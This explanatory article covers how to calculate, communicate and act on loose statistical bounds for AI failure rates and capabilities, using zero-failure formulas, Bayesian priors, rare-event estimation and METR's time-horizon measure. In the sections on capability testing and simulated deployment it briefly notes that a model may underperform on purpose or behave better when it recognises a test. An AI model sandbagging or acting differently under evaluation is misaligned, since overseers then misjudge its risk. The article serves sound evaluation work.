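# How to communicate and act on loose safety bounds

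## What a loose safety bound is

A safety bound is a claim that a risk is no higher than a stated figure, or that a capability is no lower than a stated level. People who test medicines, nuclear plants or AI systems report bounds because a test of finite length cannot determine the exact value of a small risk. A bound is loose when it may lie far from the true value. This matters only when the values that the test hasn't ruled out would lead to different decisions.

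Suppose a developer runs an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, on 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure, such as the deletion of a customer's records. The developer's rule is to release no agent that fails seriously more than once in 10,000 tasks. The usual formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. (*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, puts the number of clean trials needed for that bound at 2,995.) The test results are compatible with a true rate of 1 in 50,000, which is well within the rule, and also with a rate of 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit.

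### The terms

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a *limit*, the level of risk at which the decision changes. The developer, or in other fields a regulator, sets it independently of the test.

A *point estimate* is a single figure given as the most plausible value of a quantity. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe it as the value most compatible with the data, provided that every other assumption behind the calculation is correct. For the agent this value is zero, since no other failure rate makes a clean run so likely, but hardly anyone would believe it. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, report the same complaint from reliability engineering, that an estimate of zero for every failure not yet seen is no use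 to a cautious decision-maker.

An *upper bound* is a figure that the tester claims the true value does not exceed, and a *lower bound* is one that the tester claims it does not fall below. The *width* of a range is the distance between its two ends. When the ends are far apart, the width is easiest to give as a ratio, so a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is tenfold wide. The agent's range starts at zero, so it has no such ratio. The gap between its upper bound and the limit, which is a factor of ten, is more useful.

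The *confidence level* is how often the method behind a bound would give a correct one if the tester repeated the whole test many times. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) simulates this by repeating a test 1,000 times. Each repetition drew 3,000 sessions at random from a collection of 4,961 and calculated an upper bound on the probability of meeting a kind of failure that had not yet turned up. Each bound could then be checked against the true probability, which was calculated from the whole collection. With a 95% method, at least about 950 of the 1,000 bounds should hold. The developer of the agent has only one test and doesn't know the true probability, so it can't check its bound this way.

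The confidence level and the limit are easy to confuse because both are probabilities and both sound like safety margins. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies the reliability of control policies that a machine has learned by trial and error, distinguishes the confidence level, which deals with uncertainty from a finite sample, from the limit, which expresses how much risk is acceptable in use. For example, a tester can claim with 90% or 99% confidence that a system is "95% reliable", meaning that it fails one time in twenty.

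### Confidence, credible and worst-case bounds

The agent's bound of 1 in 1,000 is a 95% *confidence bound*, which means that, over many uses, the method that produced it gives bounds that hold 95% of the time. Most people would take it to mean that this agent's true failure rate has a 95% chance of lying below 1 in 1,000, which is wrong. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who founded the theory, considered whether one may say this of a particular interval once the data are in, and his answer was "obviously in the negative" (quoted in Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*).

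Their simplest example is a deliberately silly method for estimating an average from two observations. If the first observation is larger, the method gives an interval containing every number; otherwise it gives an empty interval. The interval contains the average exactly half the time, so this is a valid 50% method. But anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the average.

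The agent's bound also depends on the 3,000 tasks being independent of one another and a fair sample of the tasks that users will set. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three requirements for a test result to hold in real use: enough trials, test inputs that represent real use, and good behaviour that extends beyond the particular inputs tested. The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled. If the test tasks are easier than the real ones, the bound can be wrong no matter how many the developer runs.

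A *credible bound* does give the probability that people want. It comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what was believable before the test, and updates it with the results. The bound therefore depends on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through a case in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists use in imaging, and none has a serious reaction. The 95% confidence bound is 1.8%. A flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally believable, gives almost the same number. But the older agent caused serious reactions in only about 0.15% of patients, and an analyst who expects the new one to be broadly similar gets a credible bound of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the confidence bound.

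Winkler and colleagues consider the flat prior a poor choice here because it puts half its weight on rates above 50%, and nobody expects a new contrast agent to harm most patients. A flat prior is just as implausible for an AI agent that is about to be released. But a developer who wants to release an agent has a motive to find low failure rates believable, so a regulator may reasonably decline to share the developer's prior. The confidence bound and the flat-prior bound are nearly equal, which probably also explains why people switch between the two interpretations without noticing.

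A *worst-case bound* holds whenever its assumptions do, so it has no confidence level. *R-BED* uses one for a system with two safeguards. If each safeguard fails with probability 1 in 100, the probability that both fail together is at most 1 in 100, however their failures are related. (If they failed independently, it would be 1 in 10,000.) Such a bound doesn't show how far below it the true value lies. It is also only as reliable as its inputs, so if the two figures of 1 in 100 are estimates from tests, its certainty is conditional on those estimates.

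### Loose relative to a decision

Whether a bound is too loose depends on what someone wants to do with it. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, checks how often the evaluation accepts a signal where there is none. The evaluation did so in 0 of 20 cases, which gives a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the rate of false acceptance. The check passed because the researchers had set the tolerance at 20% beforehand, even though the bound is about 140 times the agent's and by most standards a very poor measurement.

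Chemists who test batches of material against a legal limit often face this. Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021) tells laboratories to account for measurement uncertainty before declaring that a batch complies. The table shows the three possible situations for the agent's limit of 1 in 10,000, with each non-zero end of a range calculated at 95% confidence.

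| Test result | Range for the failure rate | Against the limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 tasks, no failure | 0 to about 1 in 13,000 | Whole range below: compliant |
| 3,000 tasks, 3 failures | about 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 390 | Whole range above: in breach |
| 3,000 tasks, no failure | 0 to about 1 in 1,000 | Limit inside the range: undecided |

The width of the range matters most when the test result doesn't settle the decision. Three failures in 3,000 tasks leave a range more than ninefold wide, but the agent would still be unacceptable if a longer test narrowed that range around the same rate. If the agent had no failures in 3,000 tasks, a narrower range could change the decision in either direction.

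The table also obscures the fact that the developer's test could not have shown compliance. Even the best possible result, 3,000 clean tasks, leaves the upper bound at ten times the limit, so the test could only have been inconclusive or shown a breach. Showing compliance would take about 30,000 clean tasks. The developer could have known this before running any. Kaur makes the general point that the sample size and the standard of evidence together determine which claims a test can support, so a laboratory can identify those claims in advance.

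A method can also make a bound looser than the data require. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under risk regulation, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative because it holds for many kinds of data. Applied to the agent's clean run, it would give an upper bound of about 1 in 45 instead of 1 in 1,000. As the proposal acknowledges, developers may then have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

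Researchers disagree about whether a confidence interval's width measures how much a tester knows. Morey and colleagues say it doesn't necessarily. They imagine two researchers who randomly split 50 participants into equal halves and get intervals of 52 ± 2 and 53 ± 4, although neither half deserves more weight. Greenland and colleagues say width does measure precision when the statistical model is correct. The dispute hardly matters for a clean run, because the width depends only on the number of tasks once the method and confidence level are fixed.

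### Upper bounds on failure, lower bounds on capability

The tests discussed so far put an upper bound on a failure rate. Tests of dangerous capability instead put a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model breaks into a simulated company network, it can do at least that much. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions. It may also have underperformed on purpose. *Elicitation* is the effort evaluators make to bring out the most a model can do, and its quality limits what a failed attempt can show. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of AI for offensive hacking, therefore treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound and asks developers to publish it as one, along with the elicitation conditions.

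With both failure rates and capabilities, the worry is that the true value is higher than it looks, and a lower bound doesn't limit how high it could be. Kaur describes the asymmetry by how much a result should change the odds that a model can produce some harmful output. A reproduced success, from a procedure that gives a false positive one time in 100, raises those odds by a factor of 100. If the harmful output is rare enough, finding no successes barely changes the odds, however many attempts were made.

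A lower bound can still settle a decision when it reaches the threshold for action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which triggers stricter safeguards however far the model exceeds it. A score below the threshold leaves the decision unsettled unless the developer can also argue that better elicitation would not have raised the score much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in an evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

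### Two misreadings

People often mistake the upper bound for the expected value. For example, a manager who hears "1 in 1,000" might plan for 1,000 serious failures in the agent's first million tasks. Calculating an expected value from the data requires a prior. With a flat prior, the expected failure rate is about 1 in 3,000, or about 330 failures in those million tasks. A prior that favours low rates gives fewer.

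This often errs on the safe side, but not always. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders in which the newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she really had the disorder depends on the test's false-positive rate. Using the 95% upper bound for that rate, 3 in 13,000, gives a probability below 2%. Using their expected value, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%. The pessimistic assumption about the test therefore made the disorder seem less likely. Something similar could happen with a monitor that raises an alarm when an AI agent misbehaves, because the higher one assumes its false-alarm rate to be, the easier each alarm is to dismiss.

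Loose bounds can also make comparisons misleading. Suppose a rival agent fails 5 times in 30,000 tasks, an observed rate of 1 in 6,000. It looks six times safer than the first agent, whose bound is 1 in 1,000, even though the first agent has never failed and just had a shorter test. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way, and adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

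The opposite mistake is to take "no failures seen" as "no risk". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who were reporting zero deaths, or even zero complications, from keyhole operations that an event missing from a finite series can still happen. OpenAI added a similar caution to the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publishing it: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". If the agent's true failure rate were 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, it would still have a 55% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. At that rate, a million tasks in use would produce about 200 serious failures.

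A clean run is still evidence, and Kaur argues at length against critics who conclude that it is worthless. The strength of that evidence depends on which rates are being compared. A clean result on 520 test prompts shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14 when the candidate harm rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, but by only 1.3 when they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. The same calculation for the agent's 3,000 tasks gives a factor of 15 in favour of a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000, but only 1.35 over 1 in 5,000, which is the comparison that matters for the developer's decision.

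## Calculating a bound from test results

### The zero-failure formula

An agent that fails seriously with probability p on each task completes one task safely with probability 1 − p, and n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

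(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 tasks this gives 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000. If the agent's true failure rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure, which is why the bound has 95% confidence.

When p is small, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, and Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for series of more than 30 patients. It errs on the cautious side, giving 10% instead of the exact 9.5% for 30 patients and 30% instead of 26% for ten.

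The 3 depends on the confidence level. At 90% confidence it becomes 2.3, which would put the agent's bound at about 1 in 1,300. At 99% it becomes 4.6, and the bound would be about 1 in 650. Some analysts quote the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, so the constant is 3.7 and the bound is about 1 in 810. All of these figures come from the same 3,000 clean tasks, so readers can't interpret a bound unless the tester states the confidence level and whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.

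The formula also gives the number of tasks needed to establish a given limit. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999), or 29,956 tasks without a failure. A limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many tasks.

A test of that length is hard to pass, even for an agent that meets the limit. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would complete 29,956 tasks without a failure only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it would still fail the test about one time in four. A developer therefore needs either an agent with a failure rate far below the limit or a longer test that allows a few failures.

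### When there are failures

Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for this in 1934. For k failures in n tasks, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 5%. With no failures, this reduces to the formula above. Otherwise there is no simple formula, but a spreadsheet can compute the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. When failures are rare, the bound is again close to a constant divided by n.

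| Failures | Constant | Upper bound after 3,000 tasks | Tasks needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1 in 630 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1 in 480 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 1 in 390 | 77,500 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1 in 290 | 105,000 |

A single failure raises the agent's bound by a little over half. This is a much smaller change than a reader might expect on seeing "no failures" become "one failure" and the point estimate rise from zero to 1 in 3,000. The method is called exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly rather than an approximation. Failures come in whole numbers, so its bounds usually hold somewhat more than 95% of the time.

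The developer has to choose the number of tasks before testing. This table doesn't apply if they extend the test after each failure or repeat it until a run has no failures.

### From a rate to a number of failures

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure. If customers give the agent 200,000 tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 20 serious failures a day, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 200. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that look equally good on a benchmark. Over a million queries, 99.9% accuracy means 1,000 failures, while 99.999% means 10.

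If each task independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or roughly 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and produces a harmful output once per million queries. It would produce one harmful output a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days. A test of 3,000 queries would almost certainly produce none. This is why Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that are nearly impossible to observe during testing to occur regularly after release.

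Exposure also explains some limits that look absurdly strict. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this limit would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. (This implies 100 million hours in total, or about 3,300 per aircraft per year.) They find the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

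The rule of three bounds the average number of failures in 3,000 tasks, and the actual number varies around that average. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, call it incorrect to extend the rule to a forecast that the next 3,000 tasks will bring at most three failures. If the agent's true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, those tasks would bring more than three failures about 35% of the time. Under a flat prior on the rate, the chance of more than three failures is 1 in 16, slightly over 5%, so a 95% limit on the count would be four.

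### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur applies these formulas to the public suites of test prompts that developers use to check whether a model refuses harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, one of the best-known suites, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. For the largest suite compared, which has 2,100 questions, the same result gives an upper bound of 0.14%, or 1 in 701.

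The table, from Kaur's figures, shows how often a model with a given harm rate would still pass. The last column shows how many clean prompts it takes to shift the odds tenfold from that rate towards half that rate. Kaur chose half because safety reports claim that improvement most often.

| True harm rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 prompts | Clean prompts for a tenfold shift |
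|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 460,514 |

None of the eight suites has the roughly 3,000 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The suites are useful for harms that occur about once in 100 prompts but nearly useless for those that occur about once in 10,000.

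The tenfold shift is a stricter standard than the 95% bound. After 29,956 clean tasks, the agent's developer could claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, but the odds in favour of 1 in 20,000 over 1 in 10,000 would have shifted by a factor of only 4.5. Kaur derives the required shift from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a hundredfold shift. For the same two rates, this takes 92,097 clean tasks.

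Kaur also asks whether a clean result or a single failure is stronger evidence. That depends on which failure rates are being compared. One failure in the agent's test would have favoured a rate of 1 in 5,000 over 1 in 10,000 by a factor of 1.48, slightly more than the factor of 1.35 by which the clean run favours 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 5,000. But if the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, one failure would have favoured the lower rate by a factor of about 1.5, because an agent with the higher rate would be expected to fail three times.

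Kaur argues that testers should give up on benchmarks of this kind when a harm is rare enough. If testers can afford at most 100,000 independent prompts, no clean result can double the odds when the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. I would treat that figure only as a planning aid, because the ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about cost. A million automated prompts would move the boundary to 1 in 720,000. The scaling is firmer, since each tenfold drop in the rate takes ten times as many prompts.

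A better procedure is a more promising way past the boundary. Suppose a team of experts would extract a harmful answer from nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten acceptable ones. One failed attempt then shifts the odds toward the model being acceptable by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team also succeeded against nine in ten acceptable models, its failure would not shift the odds. To learn the team's success rate on unsafe models, testers have to try the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result.

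### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced the same problem decades earlier with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. The zero-failure formula works for hours as well as tasks, so showing that the failure rate is below one per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 34 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculate that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single failure with one copy of the software, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

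Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. An observer who starts with no useful knowledge and sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failure. To expect a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure. By the same reasoning, the agent has even odds of completing another 3,000 tasks safely, but only a 0.3% chance of completing a million. Strong prior evidence would improve these odds, but it would have to supply nearly all of the confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must almost believe that before testing.

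Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a developer who repairs the agent after a failure can't simply add the failure-free tasks from before the repair to those from after it.

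An AI agent is easier to test than a flight controller in one respect, because testers can run its tasks in parallel and faster than customers would set them. If each task takes ten minutes, 100 copies can finish 30,000 in about two days. Butler and Finelli accept that such acceleration can work for slow systems, but they point out that someone must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reached much the same view when they looked back at their earlier work. Cheap computing had made very long tests possible, and the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the scoring.

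They also corrected a common misreading of the 1993 paper, which other writers cite as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. The paper set no such limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

### What the formula assumes

Besides independent tasks that fairly represent real use, the calculation needs reliable scoring.

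Test tasks often come in families. Suppose the developer wrote 120 templates and made 25 variants of each. An agent that mishandles one variant is more likely to mishandle others from the same template. The usual correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 tasks count as about 880 independent tasks, and the bound loosens to roughly 1 in 290. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate for rare failures. A beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, gives about 1 in 490 for the same correlation. If all 25 variants of a template always succeeded or failed together, the developer would have only 120 independent trials and a bound of about 1 in 40.

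Testers can also count the wrong unit. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported 4 harmful results among 328 prompts, and Kaur calculates a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and reported only the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the relevant rate for users. Similarly, an expert who sends 100 messages to a model, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt rather than 100.

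Even if its tasks are perfectly independent, a test with no failures gives no information about kinds of task that it left out. Suppose 2% of customers' tasks involve moving a database, the agent fails on one in 20 of them, and the test contains none. The agent then fails on one in 1,000 customer tasks, ten times the limit, but could pass the test every time. Kaur found this kind of gap in two benchmarks, whose prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. This shows that the prompts don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur could not check this.

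OpenAI tries to narrow the gap by simulating deployment, having the new model write the next reply in realistic conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that this method predicted the rate of disallowed content after release better than deliberately difficult prompts did in six of nine categories. It did best where the rate had changed by at least half since the previous model, and was often less accurate than simpler methods where little had changed. AlgeriaTech News reports that the estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5 and occasionally by about tenfold, and that the method is unreliable for events rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For an agent that handles 20 messages per task, that threshold is one failure in 10,000 tasks, which is the same as the developer's limit.

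Realistic conversations also help with the problem that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would with customers. OpenAI's researchers found that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations.

The program that checks the agent's work can miss serious failures or raise false alarms. If it misses half of all serious failures, a clean run of 3,000 tasks supports a bound of only 1 in 500. To measure how many it misses, the developer could plant 20 known failures among the results. If the checker caught all 20, that would show, at 95% confidence, that it finds at least 86% of serious failures, provided that real ones are no harder to spot. Combining that figure with the bound on the agent doesn't automatically give another 95% bound. False alarms are less dangerous, but someone has to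 review each one, and a checker that wrongly flags one task in 1,000 would raise about 30 in a test of 30,000.

### Tasks with many steps

If an agent takes 50 steps to complete each task, a developer can count 3,000 clean tasks as 150,000 clean steps, which gives a bound of about 1 in 50,000 per step. But each task has 50 chances to go wrong, so the bound per task is still 1 in 1,000. The developer gains nothing by counting steps, and would be off by a factor of 50 if they compared the per-step bound with a per-task limit.

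Steps matter more in tests of dangerous capability, where the feared event is the agent *succeeding*. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so evaluators often divide it into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published test in which Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones.

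If forty attempts at a single milestone all fail, the upper bound on the chance of success is 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. If the same forty failed attempts are spread over four milestones, the upper bound on passing all four in a row is much lower: 0.088 to the fourth power, or about 1 in 16,600. This bound applies to one run through the task. In use, an agent might keep trying, and its chance of eventual success depends on what it loses when it fails.

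If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the test results imply that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the 1% bound holds for only 10 attempts, because the agent then needs one success at each milestone, in order, and can retry until its attempts run out, instead of needing four successes in a row.

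The gain from multiplying also disappears if the milestones share a cause of success. If 8.8% of campaigns use a strategy that works at every milestone and the rest fail at all of them, the success rate at each milestone is still 8.8%, but so is the chance of completing the whole task. Ten attempts per milestone from prepared positions can't rule this out. They also can't show that an agent would reach those positions in the same condition, or that it has no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore present their figures as conditional on these assumptions, which the test doesn't check.

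### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

Several groups have tried to avoid the long wait by making failures more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from the altered model, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. If the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely from the original, then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers and the estimate for the original is 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original would have contained no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

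On five small open models, these estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from ordinary sampling. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per question. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one of those would be harmful, so the comparison is a weak check on the lowest estimates. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and it estimates the risk for one particular question, which harmless rewording can change by several orders of magnitude.

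The same experiments show that testing one answer per question can miss many failures. One version of Llama, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when Angell and colleagues took its most likely response to each. When they drew 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. A low average failure rate may therefore offer little protection against a user who can ask repeatedly.

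Another approach, *multilevel splitting*, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A tester scores how close each run comes to failure, keeps the worst tenth, generates new runs similar to those, and repeats. If the tester does this three times and a fifth of the last group are failures, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applied this to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. It tested for extremely long answers and, in the open models, repetitive ones. Both are easy to score by degree, whereas deleting a customer's records has no obvious scale. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the paper cautions that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

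*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) provides the hardest test of these methods so far. It used very small models, so the true probabilities could be measured by running more than 4 billion random inputs. The paper compared estimates of the probability that a model outputs a particular word or word fragment, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no example of the rarest outputs and so estimated their probability as zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. The paper's own version of splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another.

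The best method depended on the penalty for each kind of error. When the penalty was much larger for underestimates than for overestimates, the method that overestimated did best. A developer checking for catastrophic failures would probably want that penalty. They should be especially wary of a method that can return zero, since the result looks the same whether the failure is impossible or the search didn't find it.

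## Finding out why a bound is wide

How to narrow a bound depends on why it is wide. The AI agent's bound is ten times its limit because 3,000 tasks are too few, so a longer run without failures would lower it. But a longer run would help very little if the test tasks were unlike the ones customers set. The table lists six causes for a tester to check, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Cause | How it shows | End of the range it affects | What would narrow the range |
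|---|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | Leaving out a few tasks moves the result a lot | Both ends, or only the upper end for a failure rate after a clean run | More independent tasks |
| Tests too easy or too hard | Scores close to 100% or to zero | Easy tests lose the upper end of a capability, hard tests the lower end | Tasks near the level where the model starts to fail |
| Weak elicitation | Scores rise with better tools, clearer instructions or a larger budget | Upper end of a capability | More effort, until scores stop rising |
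| Doubtful measurements | Repeated measurements or different graders disagree | Either end | Repeat measurements and checks on the scoring |
| Choice of statistical model | Equally reasonable models give different answers | Usually the end with less data | Data where the models disagree |
| Gap between test and use | Results in use fall outside the range | Either end | Tests on real work, and records from use |

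Most wide ranges have several of these causes. A well-documented example is the *time horizon*, a measure of AI capability from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the researchers who developed the measure wrote in a note for METR that, as far as anyone knew, the true figure could be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

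### How METR fits the time horizon

The suite that METR used in early 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to about 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Each model attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

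For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β).

To get the interval, METR draws a new suite at random from its own, sampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It fits the curve again, repeats this many times and reports the middle 95% of the horizons. The interval therefore shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. METR takes the human times, the shape of the curve and the model's tools as given.

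### Too few tasks near the horizon

In a suite of 228 tasks, only those near a model's horizon help much in estimating it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, succeeded on 94% of tasks that take people between 16 minutes and about an hour. Given that result, its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes adds almost nothing to the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 had their horizons.

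More attempts at the same tasks would narrow the bound very little, because a model usually gets the same result each time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third and failed every time on another third. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that across 26 models, 83% of the sets of attempts at one task were all passes or all fails, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated attempts were independent. METR needs new tasks for the same reason that the agent's developer would need new templates instead of more variants of the old ones.

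The simplest way to detect this problem is to remove some tasks and recalculate. METR did so with the 34 tasks that are public, in case models had trained on them. Most horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced the drop almost entirely to a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. Joel Becker of METR told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (The 14.5 hours dates from before METR corrected an error in its fit.)

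Adding tasks can also change the estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, though the new estimates were generally within the old intervals.

### Why the upper end gives way

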